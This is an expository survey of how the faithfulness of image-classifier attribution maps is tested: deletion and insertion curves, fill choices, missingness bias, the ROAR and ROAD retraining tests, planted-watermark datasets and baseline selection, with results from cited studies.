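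The difference comes from where each curve is high. With a good map, the deletion curve drops early, so most of the area under it comes from photographs that are still nearly intact. The insertion curve rises early, so it is already high while most of the image is still fill. Picard and colleagues suspect that, whatever the fill, insertion mainly gives high scores to maps that quickly turn a strange image into a more normal one.

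That would explain the steady rankings, but the 80 per cent figure doesn't prove it. Two methods' deletion curves could nearly coincide on intact photographs, where most of their area lies, and separate only once the images look strange, in which case the strange images would determine the ranking.

### Rankings on a single image

A ranking can also change from image to image when the fill stays the same. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a small convolutional network with 86 per cent accuracy and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector by replacing up to 100 single pixels per image with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

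When the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method that divides credit among the inputs, did best with random colours. When the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was among the best even though it doesn't use the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little. Replacing every pixel along an edge with one colour changes the contrast but doesn't remove the edge.

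Krippendorff's $\alpha$ measures how consistent the ranking of methods was from image to image. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and values below about 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value for any version of the test was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first and filled with random colours, $\alpha$ without the edge detector never exceeded 0.13.

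Even a method that scores better on average may produce the worse map for a particular image, much as LIME's average accuracy did not show the effect of its random seed. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and present their results as a demonstration of what can go wrong.

They also correlated, across images, the average drop from removing the highest-ranked pixels first with the average drop from removing the lowest-ranked first. The correlation for SHAP was 0.77. A good map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small drop in the second, so a positive correlation means that a method tends to look good in one test on the same images where it looks bad in the other. This is probably because some images lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed. If so, a single image's deletion score depends as much on how fragile the prediction is as on the map. Sarpong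 and Commey conclude that researchers should use several different measures and report where those measures disagree.

### What blanked regions do to a network

The class score can fall because the deleted pixels contained evidence for the class, or because the fill adds evidence for another class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that the second effect can dominate. When they blacked out 16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

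Jain and colleagues call the fill's effect on predictions missingness bias. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent squares were blacked out first, so losing the object can't be the main cause. Other colours and random noise gave similar results. Filling with a blurred copy reduced the bias, but many of the photographs are still roughly recognizable when fully blurred.

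With a vision transformer, a region can also be removed without a fill value. The model converts each 16-pixel patch into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues removed regions by dropping the tokens of their patches, and the transformer usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class.

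They then checked whether a deletion test could identify a network's own map. For each network, they tested LIME maps of the network itself, a copy trained with another seed, and the other architecture, plus a random map. On the ResNet, removing the top-ranked squares changed the prediction at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own map from a random one. On the transformer with dropped tokens, removing the squares ranked highest by the network's own map had the largest effect, followed by those from its copy's map, and the other two maps had little effect.

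The bias also affects LIME maps, because LIME makes them by hiding regions of the image. When Jain and colleagues computed the ResNet's LIME maps with eight fill colours, the highest-ranked squares agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen squares would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly, but only because its hidden regions were dropped as tokens instead of being filled with a colour.

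Convolutional networks do not all have this problem to the same degree. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet-50s that were trained differently. When they covered large parts of a photograph with the average colour, the standard version soon stopped recognizing the class, while the one trained on modern, heavily altered images still recognized it confidently. Architecture also matters. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet and a transformer with the same simple image alterations, and the transformer was less biased even with black squares. Training on images with missing squares greatly reduced the ResNet's bias, which is the idea behind retraining tests.

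### Removing information while staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues wanted a fill that removes the information in a region without producing an out-of-distribution image. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell as the fill replaced the image. No existing fill did both well, and those that removed more information pushed the images further from the training data. Many fills also weren't neutral, since the ResNet confidently predicted a class for most of them when the image was all fill.

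Their alternative is a fill image made for each network. Any image is a sum of waves with certain strengths $r$ and phases $\varphi$, where the phases determine how the waves line up. Picard and colleagues fix the strengths at their average over the dataset, which keeps the image's overall mixture of coarse and fine detail realistic. They then adjust the phases until the features $h$ that enter the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible:

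$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\,\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. If the features reach zero, only the constants in the last layer contribute to the class scores. The resulting images looked very different across the nine networks tested, which supports the paper's claim that no single image is empty for every network.

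They report a better trade-off than with any existing fill. The result on the removal measure was expected, because setting the features to zero removes nearly everything that produces the class scores. Whether such an image is in distribution is less clear. Its distance in feature space from the nearest training image is the length of the shortest feature vector in the training set, which may not be small. The features are also near zero only when the fill covers the whole image, and the optimization gives no guarantees for the mixtures of photograph and fill that a deletion test mostly uses.

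One way to keep the edited image in distribution is to have a generative model fill the deleted region with realistic content. Picard and colleagues argue against this with the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with new snow based on the rest of the image. The husky score hardly falls, so the correct map gets a bad deletion score. If the map wrongly ranked the dog first, the generative model might replace the dog with more snow. They also show two very different maps, one of them random, that lead to nearly the same repainted image and would therefore get similar deletion scores.

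Blücher and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about such inpainting. They removed random regions and measured how much of the original class probability remained. Inpainting with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, preserved the most. Its results also closely resembled those of dropping tokens in a transformer, even in the network's intermediate layers.

The two groups interpret nearly the same measurement in opposite ways. If the class score stays high after random regions are replaced, Blücher and colleagues consider the fill reliable because the network can still use the rest of the image, whereas Picard and colleagues conclude that the fill failed to remove information. The right interpretation depends on what the test is for. Inpainting tests how much information a region adds to its surroundings, and one patch of snow among many adds very little. An auditor who wants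 to know whether the classifier relies on snow at all needs a fill that removes snow.

### Combining the two scores

Blücher and colleagues also tried to make the ranking independent of the fill. They combined five fills, four numbers of superpixels and two networks into 40 versions of the test, and ranked six kinds of map and a random ordering on 100 photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the highest-ranked regions were removed first, and 23 when the lowest-ranked were removed first. In one example with three methods, integrated gradients came first in the deletion test when pieces of training photographs filled the gaps, and last when a diffusion model filled them.

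They trace part of the disagreement to the room for improvement. Let $R$ be the average deletion score of a random ordering. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a map can lower the deletion score by at most $R$ and raise the insertion score by at most $1-R$. If a harsh fill makes $R=0.1$, all the methods have to fit into a range of 0.1 on deletion, so small disturbances can reorder them. With a mild fill and $R=0.8$, insertion has the narrow range. Adding the two improvements cancels $R$:

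$$(R-\mathrm{Del})+(\mathrm{Ins}-R)=\mathrm{Ins}-\mathrm{Del}.$$

Muzellec et al. and Kim et al. used this same difference to compare their methods. Using it reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions to seven, and the remaining changes affected only neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

The subtraction removes an offset that all maps share, but not the fill's bias toward particular pixels. In the two-pixel example, the combined score equals the drop from the pixel ranked first. With a fill of 0, ranking $x_2$ first scores higher than ranking $x_1$ first (1.0 versus 0.6), but with a fill of −0.5, ranking $x_1$ first scores higher (2.1 versus 1.5).

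Picard and colleagues found the same in practice when they tested 12 methods with ten fills on a ResNet-50. The ranking by combined score was as unstable as the rankings by deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' earlier result to the fills, because the earlier study used none that remove information as thoroughly. The larger number of methods probably contributed too, because with more methods, more have similar scores and can easily swap ranks.

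Using the same fill as the test also remained an advantage. Blücher and colleagues tested Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other hidden regions. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same fill scored 0.47, and those computed with the average colour scored 0.40. This difference of 0.07 is larger than the 0.02 between the plain gradient, at 0.25, and integrated gradients, at 0.23. Blücher and colleagues find the result reassuring because even the mismatched version beat every other kind of method, the best of which scored 0.35. But the Shapley values had another advantage, since they scored the same 25 superpixels that the test removed.

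### Pixels or patches

In experiments by Blücher and colleagues, the number of superpixels predicted the ranking about as well as the fill did. Small superpixels favour sharp, scattered maps, and large ones favour smooth maps.

Deleting scattered pixels affects more of a network's input windows than deleting the same number in one block. Suppose a test deletes 500 pixels of an image 224 pixels square, about 1 per cent. The first layer of a ResNet-50 processes the image in overlapping windows 7 pixels wide, spaced two pixels apart. If the 500 pixels are scattered at random, about 39 per cent of the windows contain at least one of them. If they form a block 22 pixels wide, under 2 per cent do. Even a map of random scattered pixels can therefore lower the class score quickly, as Muzellec and colleagues found in their control experiment. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation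 Metrics* (2022) likewise concludes that the score falls both because the deleted pixels are isolated and because the information in them is lost.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that the curve for integrated gradients fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, because changing a few well-chosen pixels can disturb the network without removing the object. Occlusion did not have this problem. A test that stops after a small share of the pixels would favour integrated gradients, but one that continues to the end might not.

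When the test removes patches rather than single pixels, the pixel scores must be converted into patch scores, usually by averaging. Suppose one 16×16-pixel patch contains a pixel with a score of 50 and 255 pixels with a score of 0, while another patch scores 0.3 everywhere. A pixel test starts in the first patch, but a patch test starts with the second because the first averages only 0.2. Positive and negative scores within a patch can cancel completely. In the test with 25 superpixels by Blücher and colleagues, gradient times input had a combined score of 0.05, which rose to 0.19 when they used absolute values. Averaging barely changes a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's.

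The order of removal also complicates these scores, because the effect of removing one group of pixels depends on which groups are already gone. Chen and Nordling (2026) avoid this in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, a study of a transformer that estimates a person's pulse from video of the face. They use the SaCo measure, which splits the pixels into equal groups by score, fills each group separately and checks whether higher-scored groups have larger effects. This makes each group's effect easier to interpret, but it misses redundancy. If the output is $\max(x_1,x_2)$ and both pixels are 1, replacing either one with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both reduces it to 0. SaCo also still requires choosing a fill value and a number of groups.

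### A case study with breast MRI

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) examines how much the fill value matters for a medical transformer that classifies three-dimensional MRI scans of single breasts as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study kept 116 of its 1,022 scans for testing, and the network classified 57 per cent of those correctly.

They removed patches in steps of 5 per cent, using four methods. The first two filled the patches with a very dark or very bright value, ten standard deviations from the average and outside the range of the real scans. The third used the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patches from the transformer's calculations. The table shows deletion scores averaged over the three classes, and lower scores are better. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with the transformer's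 attention weights, which control how strongly patches influence one another.

| Ranking of patches | Very dark | Very bright | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

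With the very dark fill, the best method beats a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The dark-fill scores are probably so similar because the network stops responding to the scan. The three class probabilities sum to 1, so a network that returned the same probabilities for every scan would average exactly one third across the classes, and all the dark-fill scores are close to one third.

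Poolpol and colleagues' results suggest that the extreme dark fill mainly hides differences between methods, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout have the two lowest scores for every kind of removal, and the differences between them are well within the margins of error. With attention masking, for example, the 95 per cent interval for Grad-CAM runs from 0.314 to 0.358. A constant fill isn't necessarily bad, since filling with the lowest intensity in the scan separated the methods from random almost as well as attention masking did.

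With attention masking, HiResCAM and Grad-SAM score almost the same on deletion, but on insertion HiResCAM scores 0.583 and Grad-SAM only 0.525, against 0.505 for random. The study also tested GMAR, another attention-based method, but reports conflicting deletion scores for it under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

The choice of class mattered as much as the choice of method. Some attention-based maps are the same for every class, so for a fair comparison Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to the 0.512 of a random ranking and worse than the 0.407 of a map of the last layer's attention.

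## Retraining without the pixels, and planting known evidence

In a deletion test, the class score may fall only because the network has never seen images with filled-in regions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, address this by training a new network on the filled images. They call the test ROAR ("remove and retrain").

### Remove and retrain

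ROAR starts from a trained network and its attribution maps for every training and test image. It replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy is good, because it means the maps identified pixels the new network needed.

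Hooker and colleagues removed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels from three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, and also ran a reversed test that kept the highest-ranked pixels and removed the rest. They trained five ResNet-50s on each of the 540 altered datasets.

Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet image cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification.

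The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after removal of the top-ranked 90 per cent.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
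| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random, and SmoothGrad did worst of all. Squaring the gradients before averaging them made SmoothGrad one of the best methods. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, did about as well. The similar results are expected, because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, and the average is small when positive and negative gradients cancel.

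Squaring without smoothing ranks pixels in the same order as taking absolute values. It made the three basic methods only slightly better than random, so the large gain required both squaring and smoothing. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain the gain, but they noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

The reversed test helps to explain why ordinary SmoothGrad did so badly. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only its top-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 64.6 per cent accuracy, and those trained on only its bottom-ranked tenth reached 65.0. A signed ranking puts large positive gradients at the top and large negative ones at the bottom, so both ends can be informative. With squared SmoothGrad, the top tenth gave 55.3 per cent and the bottom tenth 12.4. Squaring separates informative pixels from uninformative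 ones much better, but the signed version selects a more useful top tenth, so whether squaring improves SmoothGrad depends on whether the test removes the top pixels or keeps them.

### The retrained network is a different network

A map can describe the original network correctly and still fail ROAR. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that relies only on a feature $x_1$, although $x_2$ would serve equally well. A correct map attributes the output entirely to $x_1$. When ROAR removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new network learns to use $x_2$, so accuracy stays the same and the map fails the test.

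Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide the loss of information. They recommend testing several removal fractions, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information disappears. In photographs, this may happen only at very high fractions, because a network can learn well from a random tenth of the pixels.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a related problem. Each example has 16 values. Only four carry information about the label, but all 16 contain some of the same random noise. They ranked the 12 uninformative values first, which they consider the worst possible ranking, and then removed values in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it did not fall until 75 per cent of the values were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

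But the original least-squares model does use the 12 values, because the best linear prediction uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the informative values. Removing them makes that model's predictions worse, so a map that gave them credit would be right. The retrained model still works because it can cancel the noise using the four informative values alone.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which can't settle what one deployed network relies on.

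### What the shape of the hole reveals

The position of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the test removes it. The retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the hole, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good map gets a bad score.

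They separate this leak from the information in the pixels with an identity. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the filled image. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left-hand side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information in the filled image beyond what the mask already reveals. The second term is the information in the mask alone, and the third is what the mask would add to the filled image. If the fill is a single recognizable colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the leak in the second.

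Rong and colleagues tested how large the leak can be by training a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10, without any pixel values. When trained on masks from integrated gradients smoothed with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent when trained on the full images.

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to recognize. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the equations for all the missing pixels are solved together. A little random noise is then added so that the network can't detect the exact averages.

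Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlation between pairs of versions.

| Versions compared | Average colour | Noisy neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-ranked first and lowest-ranked first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
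| With and without retraining, highest-ranked first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-ranked first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Squaring smoothed integrated gradients improved its result when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels and filled them with the average colour. With the neighbour average as the fill, squaring made the result worse in both removal orders. ROAR's evidence for squaring may therefore depend partly on the fill being recognizable.

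### Blocks and blurred maps

Agreement between the two removal orders doesn't prove that ROAD is right, because both could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias towards compact regions by comparing two random ways of removing pixels. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. Neither procedure used a trained network to choose the pixels, so the difference comes entirely from the arrangement of the removed pixels.

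Song and colleagues then blurred finished attribution maps with a narrow Gaussian filter. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. A blurred map can't contain more information about the network than the original, because the filter uses only the map. They conclude that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of a more informative map.

Blurring can still make a map more useful without adding information. If the map's values are noisy estimates of how much each region matters, averaging neighbouring values should improve the ranking and legitimately raise the benchmark score. Higher scores after blurring therefore don't prove that the benchmark is biased. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias, because it contains no estimate of importance that blurring could improve.

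These tests are a poor guide to how much smoothing to apply, since they nearly always give smoother maps better scores. They also make it hard to compare methods whose maps have different resolutions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better than the InputIBA method in ROAR on CIFAR-10, but that the two performed similarly once InputIBA's maps were smoothed.

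### Keeping the top pixels instead

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute ROAR's odd results mainly to negative scores. Suppose a wing marking appears in 30 photographs of terns and 70 of gulls, in a collection with equal numbers of both. The marking is evidence for "gull", so it scores positively in the gull photographs, and ROAR removes it from them. It scores negatively in the tern photographs, so ROAR leaves it there. Every photograph that still has the marking then shows a tern, and a retrained network can use it to identify those terns with certainty.

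Cai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, removal makes such shared features more informative. Their argument is compatible with Rong and colleagues' account of leakage, because in both, what remains depends on the map for a class and so reveals that class.

Pixels of the correct object can also receive negative attributions. If the map explains the softmax probability, a pixel that raises the "tern" score can still make "tern" less probable by raising the "gull" score more.

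Their remedy is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and remove the rest, so that high accuracy indicates a good map. Hooker and colleagues had dismissed this reversed test because it separated methods poorly. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues in response that the large differences in ROAR came from mixing signed and squared maps. The Birdsnap results fit this explanation, since the three basic methods are within about four points of each other in ROAR.

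The table gives accuracies, in per cent, for networks retrained on a tenth of the pixels. STL10 is another set of small photographs.

| Ranking | CIFAR-10, bottom tenth kept (ROAR) | CIFAR-10, top tenth kept | STL10, bottom tenth kept (ROAR) | STL10, top tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.3 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Plain gradient | 74.1 | 72.6 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 83.5 | 65.9 | 62.7 |
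| Integrated gradients | 79.5 | 83.9 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Every method beats random when the test keeps the top pixels. But for the gradient and SmoothGrad, the bottom tenth is at least as useful as the top tenth on both datasets. The extended version suggests that an effective method should do better with its top pixels than with its bottom ones, and only integrated gradients does so here. The mask still leaks the class in this reversed test, but the leak makes a map look better, whereas in ROAR it makes a map look worse.

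To save computation and stay closer to the original network, Cai and colleagues also propose retraining only its final layer. The earlier layers keep their weights, which partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different network. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training passes, they put the speed-up at 100 times. They combine this test with one that removes pixels in order of absolute score, and report the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better. On ImageNet, the results were:

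| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected gradients | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Expected gradients, which replaces the fixed baseline of integrated gradients with a distribution of baselines, made almost no difference on the ResNet but raised the transformer's result from 3.3 to 15.6. Adding noise helped on both models. Cai and colleagues suggest that the straight path may run through a long stretch where the transformer's output is flat, or that interactions between features cancel along it. For $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$, the gradient is zero everywhere on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both inputs score zero even though changing either one alone would change the output.

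The ranking of methods is less persuasive than these differences between networks. Cai and colleagues fill the removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, because they argue that a map only makes sense relative to its baseline. This choice fits the test to what the method measures, but it also favors integrated gradients, as a matching fill did in ordinary deletion tests. Theory led them to expect integrated gradients to rank first, and they cite its first place in the small experiments as a sign that the new test works.

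### Planting the evidence

Experimenters can also build a dataset in which they know what the network must use. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class isn't enough, because the network might ignore it and recognize the object instead. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset of dogs and birds on class-specific backgrounds. A network could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so a correct map would not necessarily highlight the background.

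They avoid it by making the original labels useless. They took photographs of two bird species and kept or swapped each photograph's label with equal probability. They then altered part of every image whose new label was positive, by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise or adding a watermark. The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that labels new images correctly must be using the alteration.

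Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34s on such datasets, and 70 of them reached over 95 per cent accuracy. For those 70 networks, they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the region where the alteration could appear, which should be close to 100 per cent. They included that region in unaltered images too, since a network may recognize the negative class by the absence of a watermark.

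None of the five methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. For a typical map, the average score would be about 3.3 times as high inside the region as outside, a difference that might be clear enough to a person looking at the heatmap.

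The measure also penalizes coarse grids. Suppose a watermark 20 pixels high runs across a 224-pixel image, centred on one row of Grad-CAM's seven-by-seven grid, and Grad-CAM highlights only that row. Interpolation spreads the highlight over a band 64 pixels high, so only about 53 per cent of the attribution falls on the watermark. A low share can therefore result from the coarse grid even when the method has highlighted the right cells.

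Two other results matter more to an auditor. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME, for example, can hide an existing watermark but can't easily add a missing one. The network also relied more on the alteration as its accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP showed this consistently, and only for watermarks.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse and colleagues, 2023) uses entirely artificial images. The dataset has 50,000 training and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each assembled from a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and it records the exact pixels each part occupies. An experimenter can render the same scene without the beak and record how the class score changes, so there is no need to choose a fill value. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one can't turn it into a different valid species.

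This design lets researchers measure how much a network relies on each part, instead of forcing it to rely on one. They can then compare an attribution map with those measurements part by part, and Hesse and colleagues consider parts closer than pixels to how people think. The comparison is less useful for choosing a noise level or map grid, because these settings can change the scores inside a beak without changing the beak's total.

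### From planted cues to natural images

The setting that works best on planted evidence can depend on which cue the experimenter plants. With integrated gradients, a black baseline would work better for a white watermark, and a white baseline for a black one. With occlusion, a small patch would work better for a small watermark, and a large patch for a brightness change across half the image. The same setting can be expected to work best on natural images only if the natural cue resembles the planted one in the properties that the setting affects.

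In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of alteration planted, even though the network design and the kind of photograph stayed the same. If a result for watermarks doesn't hold for hue shifts on similar birds, there is little reason to expect it to hold for an unknown cue in a medical scan.

A more natural dataset also makes the correct answer less certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the original label with a probability $r$ between 0.5 and 1, so that the species became informative again. They calculated that, for a perfect classifier, the altered region should receive a share of at least $1.5-r$ under the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit. Many maps gave it less. But the calculation assumes that the classifier would still be perfect if it saw only the altered region. At $r=1$, the species alone determines the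 label, so a network could ignore the watermark, and a correct map would then give the watermark no credit.

A method's failure to find planted evidence is a better guide to how it will perform on other networks than a success is. If a black-baseline map misses a dark marker that a network must be using, an auditor has good reason not to rely on that map to rule out dark markers elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues recommend training networks that are certain to use known features, and checking that the planned method highlights those features, before analysing a real model. For a hospital's scans, the planted cues could include bright and dark markers, faint scanner patterns and missing labels, each at several sizes. The auditor would then know which of these cues each setting tends to miss, but not whether that setting would reveal a cue that nobody thought to plant.

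## Whether any setting can be justified in principle

Planted evidence shows which known cues a setting misses, but an auditor looking for unknown cues still has to pick a baseline, a noise level and a grid. The auditor could defend a particular choice by appealing to axioms, a property of the model, the data distribution, the user's question, or a good score on a faithfulness test.

### Axioms, the model and the data

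The axioms of integrated gradients do not determine the baseline, but one could add an axiom that does. Suppose a second classifier treats every photographic negative exactly as the first treats the original, and we require the second's map of each negative to match the first's map of the original. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a uniform baseline $b$, integrated gradients meets this requirement for every classifier only if $b=1-b$, so the baseline has to be mid-grey. Mid-grey objects would then disappear from the map, and anyone who objected to that would reject the axiom. An axiom strong enough to determine a setting is likely to be as disputable as the setting.

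Researchers can also base a setting on a property of the model, as with the rule that picks SmoothGrad's noise level from the classifier's frequencies, or a fill image made to suit one network. Two people with the same network then get the same setting, provided they agree on which property to use. But the image that brings a network's last features closest to zero will generally differ from one that makes all its class probabilities equal, and nothing about the network determines which counts as empty. Model properties are more useful for ruling settings out. If a classifier no longer recognizes a dog at 30 per cent noise, a SmoothGrad map at that level mostly averages gradients from images that it classified as something else.

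Expected gradients takes its baselines from the data, which avoids picking a colour by hand, but how to draw a missing pixel is still unclear. Sarpong and Commey distinguish drawing it independently of the visible pixels from drawing it conditional on them. Suppose the model is $f=x_1$, and pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every image. Both are 1 in the image being explained and average 0 in the data. The Shapley value averages an input's effect over every order of revealing the inputs. With independent draws, it gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. With conditional draws, it gives each pixel ½, because either pixel reveals the other.

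If $x_2$ is a hospital's watermark, an auditor needs the independent draws, since the model ignores $x_2$. A researcher who wants to know which parts of the image carry information about the disease may prefer the even split. Both would use the same data distribution, so the distribution doesn't determine which choice is right. Draws that fit the rest of the input also require a generative model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that somebody then has to check that model too.

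Redundant inputs also limit how well a ranking can hold across retrained models. If two equally good models rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite orders, a ranking that puts one input above the other can't be the same for both models and still match each of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds a general theorem on this kind of contradiction, with a machine-checked proof. A better baseline wouldn't remove the contradiction, because it comes from the difference between the models.

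### The baseline as part of the question

The user's question is a more promising basis for choosing a baseline. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Someone asked why a picture shows an apple might mention its round shape. If asked why it shows an apple and not an orange, they would mention its colour, because both fruits are round. On this view, choosing a baseline means choosing the alternative that the question compares against, so the right baseline for the second question is an orange.

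A simpler approach is to keep a black baseline and explain the difference between the two class scores. Shih and colleagues argue that this fails because the picture never resembles an orange as it fades to black, so the orange score and its slope stay near zero and subtracting them changes little. This is more plausible for probabilities than for scores before the softmax, which needn't be near zero. In their experiments, maps from a zero baseline barely changed when the target class changed.

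Their baseline is a realistic image of the target class that stays close to the original. For an image $x$ and target class $t$, they look for

$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde x}\Big(\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert-\log R(\tilde x)-\log S_t(\tilde x)\Big),$$

where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. In practice they train a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell its output from real photographs. The classifier under study judges whether the output belongs to the target class. This detail matters. When they trained a generator with its own judge instead, the baselines looked similar but didn't change after they randomized the classifier.

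For a handwritten 0 with 6 as the target, the generator keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Integrated gradients then highlights only the strokes that differ.

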